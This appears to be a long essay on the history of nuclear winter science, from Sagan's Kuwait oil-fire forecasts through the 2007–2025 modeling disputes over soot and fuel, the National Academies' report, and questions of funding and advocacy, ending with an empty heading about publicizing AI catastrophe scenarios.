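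Opponents of climate policy quoted the remarks for years as a confession that scientists exaggerate on purpose, and many left out the last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon published a version in the American Physical Society's newsletter that began with a recommendation to stretch the truth. Schneider had never made that recommendation, and he protested in the same newsletter.

Even in full, the quotation is uncomfortable. Schneider was describing a temptation, but he said scientists "have to" leave out doubts, and he did not explain how they could be both effective and honest, as he hoped. His conduct in 1986 is a better guide to how he handled that temptation. In *Foreign Affairs*, he and Thompson rejected the apocalyptic forecasts, and they warned in the same debate that much milder cooling could still cause mass starvation.

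## The Kuwait oil fires and the decline of research, 1991 to 2006

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and later threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. In January 1991 Sagan warned that the smoke could ruin harvests across South Asia. Nobody could test a forecast of nuclear winter without a nuclear war, but scientists could check this related forecast within months. Iraq did burn the wells, but Asia escaped the disaster, and the failed forecast also damaged the reputation of nuclear winter. Few people were still studying the subject by then, and within three years the research had practically stopped.

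### The forecasts of January 1991

Sagan appeared on ABC's *Nightline* on January 22, as the first wells caught fire. Discover (1992) quotes him as saying, "We think the net effects will be very similar" to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which ruined crops in North America and Europe the next year. He said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere too.

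Sagan and Turco were more careful in print. Their article *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), published in the Los Angeles Times on January 30, considered what would happen if all 363 of Kuwait's productive wells burned. Sunlight would warm the soot, which would rise and drift east. The smoke "might well stretch over all of South Asia," and perhaps over 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. Spring and summer frosts could destroy the rice crop. They said they could not be certain of this, but considered the danger to the food of hundreds of millions of people "likely enough that it should affect the war plans." They ruled out damage to the ozone layer and any measurable greenhouse warming. A longer version, *Soot clouds over Islam* (1991), added that a drop of only 3 or 4°C could destroy the grain crop of Canada and the American Midwest.

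David Morrison, a former student of Sagan's, defends him in *Man for the Cosmos* (2007), arguing that he kept his predictions conditional and said only that nobody could show the fires would be harmless. This defense is too generous. It roughly fits the newspaper article, but Sagan's phrase "in the cards" is a forecast. Turco blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out." Sagan had only about two minutes on the air, but he could have said in a few seconds that he was unsure.

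Other scientists disagreed about how bad the fires would be. Birks, who had written the 1982 *Ambio* paper with Crutzen, expected significant climatic effects only if 300 to 500 wells burned out of control for several months, according to *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire* (Roylance, 1991). Turco calculated that the Middle East might cool by up to 3°C on average. He later called comparisons with nuclear winter "irrelevant," because the fires would make less than 1 percent as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war. Pollack, Toon and Ackerman, the other three TTAPS authors, did not support the warning, because they could not see how enough smoke would reach the stratosphere.

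Singer, who had argued against nuclear winter since 1984, debated Sagan on *Nightline*. He said the smoke would rise only about 3,000 feet and that rain would remove it in three to five days, according to American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018). Richard Small, who was disputing Turco's fuel estimates at the time, predicted that most of the smoke would stop rising at about two miles. British and German teams expected cooling near the fires but no effect on the monsoon. The drilling engineer Larry Flak said in the Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded* that at worst 1 to 2 million barrels of oil would burn each day.

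### What the aircraft found

Iraqi troops set 610 fires as they left Kuwait in late February, and firefighters put out the last one on November 6. More wells burned than Birks or Sagan and Turco had assumed, and they burned for months. The fires therefore met the conditions attached to the forecasts, so too few fires or too short a burning time could not explain the result.

Peter Hobbs, who had failed to get money for research flights over forest fires in 1985, now got it for flights over Kuwait. From May 16 to June 12, he and Lawrence Radke led measurements from two aircraft. Their paper *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, published in *Science* in May 1992, describes the measurements. The table compares their findings, and a few from Discover, with the forecasts.

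| | Forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oil burned per day | 1 to 2 million barrels (Flak); 2 million (Birks) | About 4.6 million barrels |
| Soot per day | About 33,000 tonnes (Birks) | About 3,400 tonnes |
| Height of the smoke | Upper troposphere (Turco); about 3 km (Small); about 1 km (Singer) | Mostly about 3 km, never seen above 6 km |
| Time in the air | Three to five days (Singer) | Probably days |
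| Regional cooling | Up to 3°C on average (Turco) | 4°C in Bahrain in May; up to 11°C at times in Kuwait |
| Monsoon | Might fail (Sagan and Turco); unaffected (British and German teams) | Did not fail |

The forecasts of soot were the furthest off. Birks's figures imply about 17 kilograms of soot per barrel of oil:

$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{kg per month}}{30\ \text{days} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{barrels per day}} \approx 17\ \text{kg per barrel}.$$

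The measured rate was about 0.7 kilograms, less than a twentieth as much. The oil burned more efficiently than researchers had expected. Some plumes were white because the wells also expelled brine, and their smoke was mostly salt.

The Kuwait fires were too weak to push their smoke through the layers of stable air over the region. Even smoke that had traveled 1,600 kilometers in two days stayed far below the stratosphere, which began at about 13 kilometers. The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) said the smoke stayed low because it was not black enough to absorb much heat, but this explanation is incomplete. About 100 kilometers from the fires, the thickest smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight and let only about 10 percent through. Near noon, the sun was heating the smoke at a rate of about 25°C per day. Hobbs and Radke saw some of it rise in the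 sunlight, but not far.

The smoke also attracted water, although many researchers had expected oily soot to repel it. Cloud droplets formed easily on the particles, so Hobbs and Radke inferred that clouds and rain would remove the smoke within days. Singer was right about the quick removal and the lack of a global effect, but the smoke rose several times higher than he had said.

The local effects were serious. Bahrain, about 400 kilometers from Kuwait, had its coldest May in 35 years. Morrison is therefore wrong that the fires had no climatic effects "even on a local scale," and Turco's forecast for the region was reasonably good. The forecast for the rest of Asia failed because so little smoke reached it.

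### What the fires could test

The Kuwait fires gave researchers their first good measurements of smoke from very large oil fires. The 1990 TTAPS review had assumed that 3 to 10 percent of burning petroleum would become soot, with an average of 6 percent. In the plumes from the wells, the figure was only 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Pools of burning oil, which are more like a bombed refinery burning, produced 1.6 percent in one fire and 2.8 percent in another. Hobbs and Radke concluded that, if the comparison was valid, the nuclear winter calculations might assume too much soot.

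This correction is smaller than it looks, because petroleum supplied only about 34 percent of the soot in those calculations. Using the average of the two pool fires, 2.2 percent, the total becomes

$$66\% + 34\% \times \frac{2.2}{6} \approx 78\%$$

of the original estimate. Even if oil produced no soot at all, two-thirds of the total would remain. The fires provided no measurements of soot from burning wood, plastics or asphalt.

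The fires also showed that solar heating does not always lift dark smoke to great heights. Sagan and Turco had relied on that process, so this was a failure for them, but it was less surprising given the three-dimensional models, in which small amounts of smoke washed out quickly. Even the smallest release in the Los Alamos simulations was 5 teragrams (5 million tonnes). The Kuwait fires emitted about 12,000 tonnes of fine particles a day and would have taken more than a year to produce that much.

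The fires also did not test the effects of a city firestorm. Kuwait had hundreds of separate fires, each with its own plume, which together burned about 620,000 tonnes of oil a day. The 12 square kilometers of Hamburg that burned in 1943 held about 5.6 million tonnes of fuel, at an estimated 470 kilograms per square meter. Although wood gives less than half as much heat per kilogram as oil, Hamburg's fuel held as much heat as Kuwait's fires released in three or four days, and most of it burned in a single night. A fire that concentrated can drive its smoke through stable air that would stop the plume from an oil well. Rain might also remove city smoke more slowly, because the smoke would contain less salt.

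Sagan conceded the error in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, four years after the broadcast and to a much smaller audience. He wrote that it had been pitch black at noon and that temperatures over the Persian Gulf had dropped 4 to 6°C, but that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared."

### Why research nearly stopped

Scouras and colleagues counted the comprehensive scientific studies of nuclear winter and a selection of policy papers. Publications peaked soon after 1983 and fell to one or two a year by 1987, so most of the decline came before the end of the Cold War and the Kuwait oil fires. Publication had essentially stopped by 1994 and did not resume until 2007.

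Researchers had not concluded that the danger was small. The last studies, from the early 1990s, used longer simulations and models that linked the atmosphere to the ocean. They still predicted severe cooling on land after a large war, and found that the sea could be up to 5°C colder 20 months later.

Scouras and colleagues consider four explanations for why governments lost interest, and give the most weight to the end of the Cold War. A large nuclear war came to seem very unlikely, both sides cut their arsenals, and agencies moved their money to more pressing problems. Interest in everything nuclear fell at the same time, which suggests the cause was not specific to nuclear winter. The end of the Cold War explains well why interest finally ended in the early 1990s, but it cannot explain the drop by 1987, when the superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads. It also does not explain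 why American officials showed so little interest after 2000, as the arsenals of India and Pakistan grew and North Korea built its own.

Officials and scientists also never agreed on what to do about nuclear winter, but this does not explain why research declined when it did. The disagreement was at least as strong in 1984 and 1985, when Congress was holding hearings and ordering reports. Abolition would have required the participation of every nuclear state and a reliable way to catch cheaters, and the Pentagon worried that smaller arsenals or different targets would weaken deterrence. A government has little reason to pay for research if it dislikes every policy the results might support, so the disagreement may still have made funding harder to get.

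Scientific uncertainty is harder to assess as a cause of the decline, because it can justify more research as well as less. By 1987 the climate modelers had done most of what their computers allowed, and the National Research Council and SCOPE had published their assessments. The largest remaining questions were about fuel, fires and rain. Answering them would have required city surveys and large fire experiments, which were expensive and hard to fund. This probably explains much of the early decline, although Scouras and colleagues do not make the argument in this form.

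Their last explanation is that nuclear winter was political from the start. Sagan's support for disarmament gave officials who disliked the theory a "ready excuse" to ignore it, although the study finds that the idea that the science was purely political has been largely discredited. The timing partly supports this explanation, because the fiercest attacks, by Emanuel and Seitz, came in 1986, as publications were falling. But the government was still pursuing the subject that year. Congress asked the Pentagon to redo its 1985 report, and a law covering 1986 and 1987 required the United States to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union.

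The dispute over credibility can therefore explain part of the decline between 1985 and 1987, though nobody has separated its effect from that of the milder forecasts and the completed assessments. It explains little about why research finally stopped. The Kuwait episode could have discouraged only the one or two studies a year that remained, and it is not among the four explanations, but it may have done more to keep researchers away afterwards. Morrison's earlier essay *Carl Sagan: The People's Astronomer* says the episode undermined the whole nuclear winter scenario and left Toon and Pollack "especially disillusioned," but Toon helped to restart the research in 2007.

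### What it cost Sagan

In 1992, the year after the fires, the National Academy of Sciences considered Sagan for membership. The astronomers supported him, but members of other sections objected, which forced a debate and a vote of the full membership. According to Morrison, Sagan needed two-thirds of the votes and got barely half. Morrison describes the vote right after calling Kuwait Sagan's "most serious scientific blunder".

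Two accounts of the vote point mainly to Sagan's fame and do not mention nuclear winter, though the order of events suggests a connection. In *Popular & Pilloried*, the physicist Gregory Benford reports that much of the opposition came from particle physicists, who disliked Sagan's public persona, called him arrogant and thought his research was not good enough. Benford suspected envy. Gizmodo's *Why Was Carl Sagan Blackballed from the National Academy of Sciences?* cites a person at the meeting who blamed his television work, which some members considered "fluff."

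These complaints predated the theory. Harvard had denied Sagan tenure in the late 1960s, when some colleagues already thought he was promoting himself. In 1980 *Time* reported that some scientists accused him of overstating his case and blurring fact and speculation. Nuclear winter and Kuwait gave such critics new examples, and both involved a prediction that turned out too severe. In *Carl Sagan*, a memoir published by the Academy itself, Morrison (2014) says that the public disputes over nuclear winter "made him many enemies."

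Sagan fell about 17 percentage points short. Nuclear winter decided the result only if roughly one voter in six rejected him because of it and would otherwise have supported him. That is possible in a secret ballot, but no published account shows it. In 1994 the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, which honored both his research and the popular work that had counted against him two years earlier.

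## Renewed research and the dispute over soot, 2007 to 2026

Research on nuclear winter resumed in 2007, when Brian Toon and Richard Turco, two of the TTAPS authors, worked with Alan Robock, a climatologist at Rutgers University. Using a modern climate model, they found that even a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small bombs could cool the whole Earth for a decade. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the same war and found no nuclear winter. The two groups disagree mainly about how high the soot would rise, and hardly anyone has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

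### A small war and a large one

In the small war, India and Pakistan each drop 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, the size of the Hiroshima bomb, on the other's most crowded urban areas. In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) estimated that rain would remove some of the soot from the fires and 1 to 5 teragrams would reach the upper troposphere. They calculated that small bombs on city centers could make about 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as the large wars studied earlier. The 100 bombs total 1.5 megatons, so the upper estimate of 5 teragrams works out to 3.3 teragrams per megaton. In the group's large war, 5,000 megatons produce 150 teragrams, or 0.03 teragrams per megaton.

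In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) used a NASA climate model to simulate the release of 5 teragrams of soot over a single point in Pakistan on May 15. They ran the simulation three times for ten years each. Sunlight heated the soot, which rose nearly to the top of the stratosphere. Its mass took six years to decline to 37 percent of the original amount, compared with one year for particles from a volcanic eruption. The Earth's average temperature dropped by 1.25°C for several years and was still 0.5°C below normal after ten. By comparison, the Earth had warmed by about 0.7°C over the previous century. Most climate models of the 1980s could not have shown such a long effect, because their atmospheres did not extend high enough and they simulated only a few weeks or months.

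The 1.25°C cooling was the result for the most soot in Toon's estimated range. With 1 teragram, the bottom of the range, the cooling after a year was about a fifth as large, roughly 0.25°C. The paper's abstract gives neither the range nor the smaller result.

Robock and his colleagues also tested what would happen if the soot started only 1 or 2 kilometers above the ground. Rain removed about half of it within 15 days, but the rest still rose into the stratosphere. If their model is right, a city fire does not have to be very intense to affect the climate. This result became important later because other models contradict it.

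A team led by NCAR simulated the small war again with a model that also included atmospheric chemistry, land and sea ice. *Regional nuclear war would have global reach* (2014), a news release from UCAR, the consortium that runs NCAR, presents the team's results as more severe than earlier ones.

The world's nuclear arsenal had shrunk to about a third of its 1980s size. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, asked whether the remaining weapons could still cause a nuclear winter. Georgiy Stenchikov, who had run the first Soviet simulation with Aleksandrov in 1983, now worked at Rutgers.

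| Smoke | War | Largest global cooling | Loss of rain and snow | Time for the smoke to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teragrams | 100 small bombs, India and Pakistan | 1.25°C | About 10% | 6 years |
| 50 teragrams | A third of the world's arsenal | A little under half of the 150-teragram figure | About 22% | 5.5 years |
| 150 teragrams | The world's entire arsenal | 7 to 8°C | About 45% | 4.6 years |

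With 150 teragrams of smoke, simulated summers were more than 20°C colder over large parts of North America and more than 30°C colder over much of Eurasia. In Iowa, the daily low stayed below freezing for more than a year. After a decade, the whole Earth was still 4°C colder, compared with about 5°C colder than now at the depth of the last ice age. Robock and his colleagues would not call the temperatures after the 50-teragram war a "winter," although they expected its effects to be severe.

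The team took its figure of 150 teragrams of smoke from the middle of the range in the 1990 TTAPS review, rather than estimate how much the fires would make. They called the total amount of smoke the greatest uncertainty. Their evidence that burning cities send smoke to great heights was weak. They cited two writers who had not measured the smoke's height: Jack London, in a magazine report on the San Francisco fire of 1906, and Kurt Vonnegut, in *Slaughterhouse-Five*, his novel about the bombing of Dresden.

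Comparing the two wars by mass alone is misleading. In the small war, the team treated the particles as pure soot, which absorbed 6.2 square meters of light per gram. In the large war, they assumed a mixture of soot, paler smoke and dust, which absorbed only 2.0. The large war therefore had 30 times the mass but only about 10 times the absorption:

$$\frac{150 \times 2.0}{5 \times 6.2} \approx 9.7.$$

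Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, simulated the large war again with a newer climate model and found that global temperatures fell by more than 8°C. In this model soot particles clumped into fluffy clusters, which shortened their time in the air without reducing the cooling. The result is good evidence that the cooling does not depend on one climate model, but it is not evidence about the fires, because the team included Robock and Toon and again used 150 teragrams of soot. Coupe's team also described all of it as black carbon. SCOPE had expected about 30 teragrams of soot from a 6,000-megaton war, a fifth as much.

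### From cooling to famine

A small drop in the global average temperature can hurt farmers by shortening the time between the last frost of spring and the first of fall. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports that the India-Pakistan war could shorten the growing season by up to 20 days across much of the Northern Hemisphere in the first year.

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers and her colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They concluded in *Nature Food* that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. For the war with 100 small bombs, which they assumed would produce 5 teragrams of soot, they estimated about 255 million deaths from hunger. The figure of 2 billion assumes about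 37 teragrams, from hundreds of larger weapons.

These estimates assume that people have eaten all the stored food and that international trade in food has stopped. They also assume that each country divides what it produces so that as many people as possible get just enough to survive, and everybody else gets nothing. The assumption about trade greatly increases the estimated number of deaths, because a few countries would have food to spare while importers starved. Assuming strict rationing reduces the estimate, since no government has ever distributed food so efficiently. Nobody knows which of these two assumptions is further from the truth, or how quickly farmers would switch to hardier crops.

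The famine figures also depend entirely on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. If the fires cannot lift it there, the only remaining cause of famine is the loss of trade, as in SCOPE's calculation for Japan.

### Los Alamos finds no nuclear winter

The 2007 studies had assumed a height for the soot, which Reisner and colleagues (2018) tried to calculate in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. Working at Los Alamos, they simulated the fireball of a 15-kiloton bomb, the fire it started and the rise of the smoke, then put the soot from 100 such fires into a global climate model.

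The fires made about 3.7 teragrams of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where rain could remove it. The effects on global temperature were much smaller than in earlier studies, lasted no more than five years, and appeared mainly in the high Arctic. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The team judged significant global cooling from such a war "highly unlikely."

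They also ran their climate model with 5 teragrams of soot at altitudes of about 9 to 13 kilometers, as Robock had done, and got a similar drop in temperature and rainfall. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high up.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected to the fire simulation in a published comment in 2019. The Los Alamos team listed their four objections and answered them in its *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019):

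- **There was too little fuel.** The team ran new simulations with a range of fuel loadings.
- **The wind was too strong for a firestorm.** The team answered that its wind at the surface was 2.4 meters per second, below the threshold.
- **The model left out the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses into cloud.** The team agreed that this needed more research.
- **The simulation was too short.** The team answered that the fire emits most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere early on.

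The first objection is the most serious. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Los Alamos simulation used the area around a country club in Atlanta. That area averaged 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimeter, and the target area itself had only about 0.14 grams. Fires in the Second World War suggest that a firestorm needs more than 4 grams per square centimeter. An American suburb is a poor substitute for the center of Karachi or Mumbai.

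The Los Alamos team agreed that its fire had not become a firestorm. It argued that one would be unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because most buildings there are concrete. This is reasonable, since Hiroshima was built largely of wood. But furniture, plastics and fuel burn inside concrete buildings too, and nobody knows how well they would burn after the blast knocked the buildings down.

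The reply also weakened the original conclusion. In 2018 the team had called significant cooling highly unlikely, but a year later it wrote that researchers still had to fill critical gaps before anyone could make "any meaningful assessment of the probability of global nuclear winter."

### What makes the results differ

Wagman and colleagues at Livermore studied the same 100 bombs with different amounts of fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). With 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimeter, rain and other processes quickly removed the soot, and the average climate did not change. With 16 grams, and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The popular science website ZME Science reports the cooling as 1 to 1.5°C.

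| | Rutgers and Colorado, 2007 | Los Alamos, 2018 | Livermore, 2020, light fuel | Livermore, 2020, dense fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square centimeter | About 19 grams burned (estimated below) | 0.91 grams available on average | 1 gram burned | 16 grams burned |
| Firestorm | Assumed | Did not form | Unlikely, with so little fuel | Assumed for all 100 bombs |
| Soot | 5 teragrams | 3.7 teragrams | Less, because less fuel burns | About 5 teragrams |
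| Height of the soot | Upper troposphere, chosen in advance | Nearly all below 12 km, calculated | Troposphere | Reaches the stratosphere |
| How long the effect lasts | Soot falls to 37% in 6 years | Up to 5 years, and weak | No global effect | About 4 years |
| Global cooling | 1.25°C | Much smaller, mainly in the Arctic | None | 1 to 1.5°C |

The 19 grams in the table is a rough estimate. To make 5 teragrams of soot, each of the 100 fires has to produce 50,000 tonnes. If 2 percent of the fuel becomes soot, each fire must burn 2.5 million tonnes. Spread over about 13 square kilometers, the area that burned at Hiroshima, this comes to

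$$\frac{2.5\times10^{12}\ \text{g}}{1.3\times10^{11}\ \text{cm}^2} \approx 19\ \text{g/cm}^2.$$

This is almost twice what TTAPS assumed for inner cities but less than half of what Hamburg held. It is possible in a dense city center but unlikely across a whole suburb, where TTAPS assumed only 1.5 grams would burn.

The difference in heat explains much more of the disagreement than the difference in soot. The Los Alamos fires produced 3.7 teragrams of soot, three-quarters of Robock's 5, but only a small fraction of the heat needed to lift it. The Los Alamos team assumed that all the burned fuel became soot, which it described as an upper bound, so each fire made about 37,000 tonnes of soot from about 37,000 tonnes of fuel. The estimate above requires 2.5 million tonnes of fuel per fire, nearly 70 times as much. If only 2 percent of the fuel in the Los Alamos fires had become soot, the total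 would have been less than 0.1 teragrams.

Fuel loading is therefore the main reason for the difference, and Livermore's two cases show its effect within a single study. But it may not be the only reason. In one of its new simulations, the Los Alamos team raised the fuel to about 73 grams per square centimeter, more than Hamburg had, and got a firestorm, but only about 0.2 of 3.2 teragrams of soot reached the stratosphere. Going by Robock's result for 1 teragram, that amount would cool the Earth by about 0.05°C.

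This result is weaker evidence against the 2007 studies because the simulation left out condensing water. Redfern and colleagues, a Colorado group that included Toon, simulated 16 fires in different weather. They used a light fuel load, 1.3 grams per square centimeter, so they could not show what a burning city would do. Humid air raised the smoke more than any other change they made, while stronger winds and more stable air kept it lower. The Los Alamos simulation used dry, stable air, and both conditions tend to keep smoke low. In their 2022 paper "Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere," N. Tarshish and D. Romps concluded that plumes need the heat released by condensing water to rise that high.

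However, Redfern's model did not let rain remove any smoke, so like Cotton's Denver simulation in the 1980s, it left open how much of the extra soot lifted by humid air would wash out in the rain.

The original Los Alamos fire simulation also covered only 40 minutes, whereas sunlight takes days to lift soot. Robock placed the soot in his model just below the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it in. A count of the soot that a fire sends directly into the stratosphere therefore misses some that might get there later.

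There is now evidence from real fires that sunlight can lift smoke this way. In 2019 Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, reported in *Science* that smoke from Canadian forest fires had risen from about 12 to 23 kilometers in two months. The smoke from Kuwait had not done this because it was too low and too thinly spread. The Canadian observations confirm an important step in the theory, but they do not show that smoke from a burning city would reach the stratosphere, because thunderstorms over the forest fires had already carried the smoke to the bottom of it.

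The models still give different results for soot released near the ground, as in the 2007 test. In Robock's model, half of this soot rose to the stratosphere, while in the Los Alamos and Livermore models it disappeared quickly. One possible reason is that Robock put all 5 teragrams into one column of the model, where the highly concentrated soot heated the air strongly. Soot from 100 separate fires would start out much more thinly spread.

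Cities have burned on a comparable scale only in the Second World War. In 2018 Robock and Brian Zambri looked for a drop in temperature after American bombers burned 69 Japanese cities in 1945 and could not distinguish one from natural variation. The fires were spread over six months and probably made much less soot than 5 teragrams, so the result is weak evidence for either side.

Robock's 1.25°C is best understood as the result of a severe version of the war, in which every bomb starts a large fire in a fuel-rich district and the amount of soot is at the top of Toon's range. The Livermore team got similar cooling from similar assumptions, which it called a worst case, but found that the effect on sunlight lasted only about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. The Los Alamos result describes a suburban fire in dry weather well. None of these results is an estimate of the average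 outcome if 100 bombs hit real cities in South Asia, some of them dense and some not.

The amount of soot also depends on the region. The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, a study of 100 such bombs near the Ukraine-Russia border, estimates that the region holds 210 to 450 teragrams of fuel for 30 million people. If 2 percent of the burned fuel became soot, producing 5 teragrams of soot would require burning 250 teragrams of fuel, which exceeds the lower estimate and is more than half of the higher one. Researchers therefore cannot assume that 100 small bombs would produce 5 teragrams of soot everywhere.

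### The National Academies' report

In its defense law for 2021, Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole subject. Their committee first studied classified work on emissions from nuclear fires, then published a report in June 2025. The committee was not asked to cover radioactive fallout.

The committee proposed four wars for future studies to use:

- 2,000 warheads between major powers
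- 400 warheads between major powers
- 150 warheads between regional powers
- a single warhead

The largest is much smaller than the 25,100-weapon war in the National Research Council's 1985 study. The committee thought a country would probably use about half its arsenal and keep the rest in reserve, so Robock's 150-teragram war, which uses everything, is an extreme case by this standard. But Toon, Robock and Turco argued in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008) that a few thousand weapons would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

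The committee considered the climate's behavior relatively well understood, but found much larger uncertainties about fires and their emissions, and about how ecosystems and people would respond. Researchers know less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests. They do not know how rubble burns, how much of the smoke would be soot, or how much of it rain would remove. The committee also criticized the simple assumptions about smoke height in many earlier studies and recommended testing a range of heights and amounts of smoke.

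Newer chemistry could change the estimates of ozone loss. In 2021 Bardeen and colleagues calculated that 5 teragrams of soot would destroy about a quarter of the world's ozone at the worst point, and 150 teragrams about three-quarters. After a war that produced the larger amount, soot would at first shield the ground from ultraviolet light, but the radiation would become extreme as the soot cleared. The committee pointed out that such studies had not properly included the organic material in smoke, which also affects ozone, but did not say whether including it would make the losses larger or smaller.

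Its main recommendation was a series of model comparisons, in which several groups run their models with the same inputs. Climate scientists have long used this method to find out why their forecasts of global warming differ. For nuclear winter, one comparison would test models of how fires raise smoke, and the range of results would then be used as inputs for the climate models. This would directly address the dispute between Los Alamos and Rutgers, because each group has mostly tested its own assumptions.

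The report did no modeling of its own and did not link any of the four wars to a particular amount of cooling. It also did not rank its many recommendations, which was cautious but gave a government with a small budget little help in deciding what to fund first. The table above suggests starting with fuel in cities and the rise of smoke in moist air.

At the launch, committee members told reporters that only the larger wars would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. They called the outcome of smaller wars "context dependent." This fits the Livermore results. They also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

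### Developments in 2026

Toon complained in 2026 that the government had not acted on the report. CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), Stanford University's announcement of his lecture on October 13, says that federal agencies have avoided the problem for four decades and still have no program to study it. It also says that no measurements of smoke from burning buildings exist. Making such measurements would cost far less than another decade of argument about models. The announcement also suggests using satellite measurements of buildings to estimate fuel, and aircraft measurements of wildfire smoke to study how smoke rises.

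The announcement calls for an estimate of the "most probable" number of deaths in a nuclear war but does not give one. It says that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people and that the collapse of farming could kill ten times as many, approaching the population of the planet. The second figure depends on every step that the announcement later calls uncertain, from the choice of targets to the response of crops. The announcement also compares nuclear war with the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, while acknowledging that the impact was more extreme. The impact shows that enough material in the air can cause mass extinction, but it does not show how much soot a nuclear war would produce.

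Some of the group's data are now easier to check. In 2026 Cheryl Harrison and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, published a paper on making their climate and impact results accessible to other researchers. In the 1980s critics waited years for the details behind the TTAPS paper. Access to the results will help people who study crops, fisheries or trade, but it cannot resolve uncertainty about the fire assumptions used in the models.

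The UN General Assembly also commissioned a review. In December 2024 it created a 21-member Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War and asked it to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against creating it, whereas no government had objected to the UN's 1988 report. The panel's assignment is broader than the National Academies' and includes radiation.

On November 3, 2026, the Pugwash conferences published a collection of papers from a June workshop in Stockholm. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) presents the collection in its introduction as a way to connect the UN panel's scientific work with policy, especially in the Nordic countries. Joseph Rotblat, one of Pugwash's founders, had advised *Ambio* more than 40 years earlier.

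### Advocacy and funding

Robock has combined research and advocacy more openly than most of the TTAPS team did in print. The study of the 150-teragram war ends with a policy section that calls for immediately cutting the American and Russian arsenals to the size of Britain's, France's and China's. It says that "only nuclear disarmament" can completely remove the danger. It also dismisses missile defense because it "still does not work after 20 years of trying," a claim that a climate model cannot support.

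In both 2007 papers, Robock and colleagues credit the debate over nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race. In the paper on the larger war, they add that they know of no study of how much the theory mattered compared with other causes. Robock and colleagues went further in a 2023 opinion article called "How nuclear winter has saved the world, so far." Gorbachev's remark in 2000 gives this idea some support, but the title states as fact a claim that historians have mostly doubted.

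Robock's website, *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, lists his scientific papers alongside campaign articles, talks and links to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. On it he thanks the National Science Foundation, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute for support. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on nuclear weapons and AI, has funded a $4 million research program. In 2022 it gave an award to Robock, Toon, Turco and Stenchikov.

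The government laboratories have interests of their own. The Department of Energy paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies, partly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A finding that even small nuclear wars would cause worldwide famine would be awkward for that agency. The agency also helped to launch the National Academies' report, and the committee wants it to coordinate some of the future work on fuel and war scenarios.

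Money from disarmament advocates cannot explain the original finding of a catastrophe, because the researchers reached that conclusion before they received the money. The National Science Foundation, a government agency with no obvious stake in disarmament, funded the 2007 climate simulations, and the Future of Life Institute did not exist until 2014. The group that advocates now support does find a catastrophe while the weapons laboratory finds none, and the advocates' funding may affect which studies come next.

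Livermore is even stronger evidence against a simple link between funding and findings. Livermore and Los Alamos are both weapons laboratories and had the same kind of funding, but Livermore found that dense fires could cool the Earth about as much as Robock had calculated. Los Alamos also confirmed Robock's climate results when it used his soot estimate.

Funding or political views could still have influenced the inputs. Robock's group used the top of its soot range in its main case, and Los Alamos chose a suburb with little fuel. Each choice favored the result one might expect from that group. But there are only three groups, and their members also differ in training, methods and earlier work, so nobody can separate the effect of funding from that of the scientists' existing beliefs. No document shows a funder asking for a particular answer.

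The 2007 researchers made an important improvement on 1983 by having their work reviewed in public. The journal posted a draft of *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, the paper on the small war, in November 2006, five months before the final version. The review record shows comments from an anonymous referee and from Michael MacCracken, followed by Robock's reply. Anyone could read the draft and the criticism during the review, whereas in 1983 only invited specialists could.

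## What the case implies for researchers who publicize AI catastrophe scenarios

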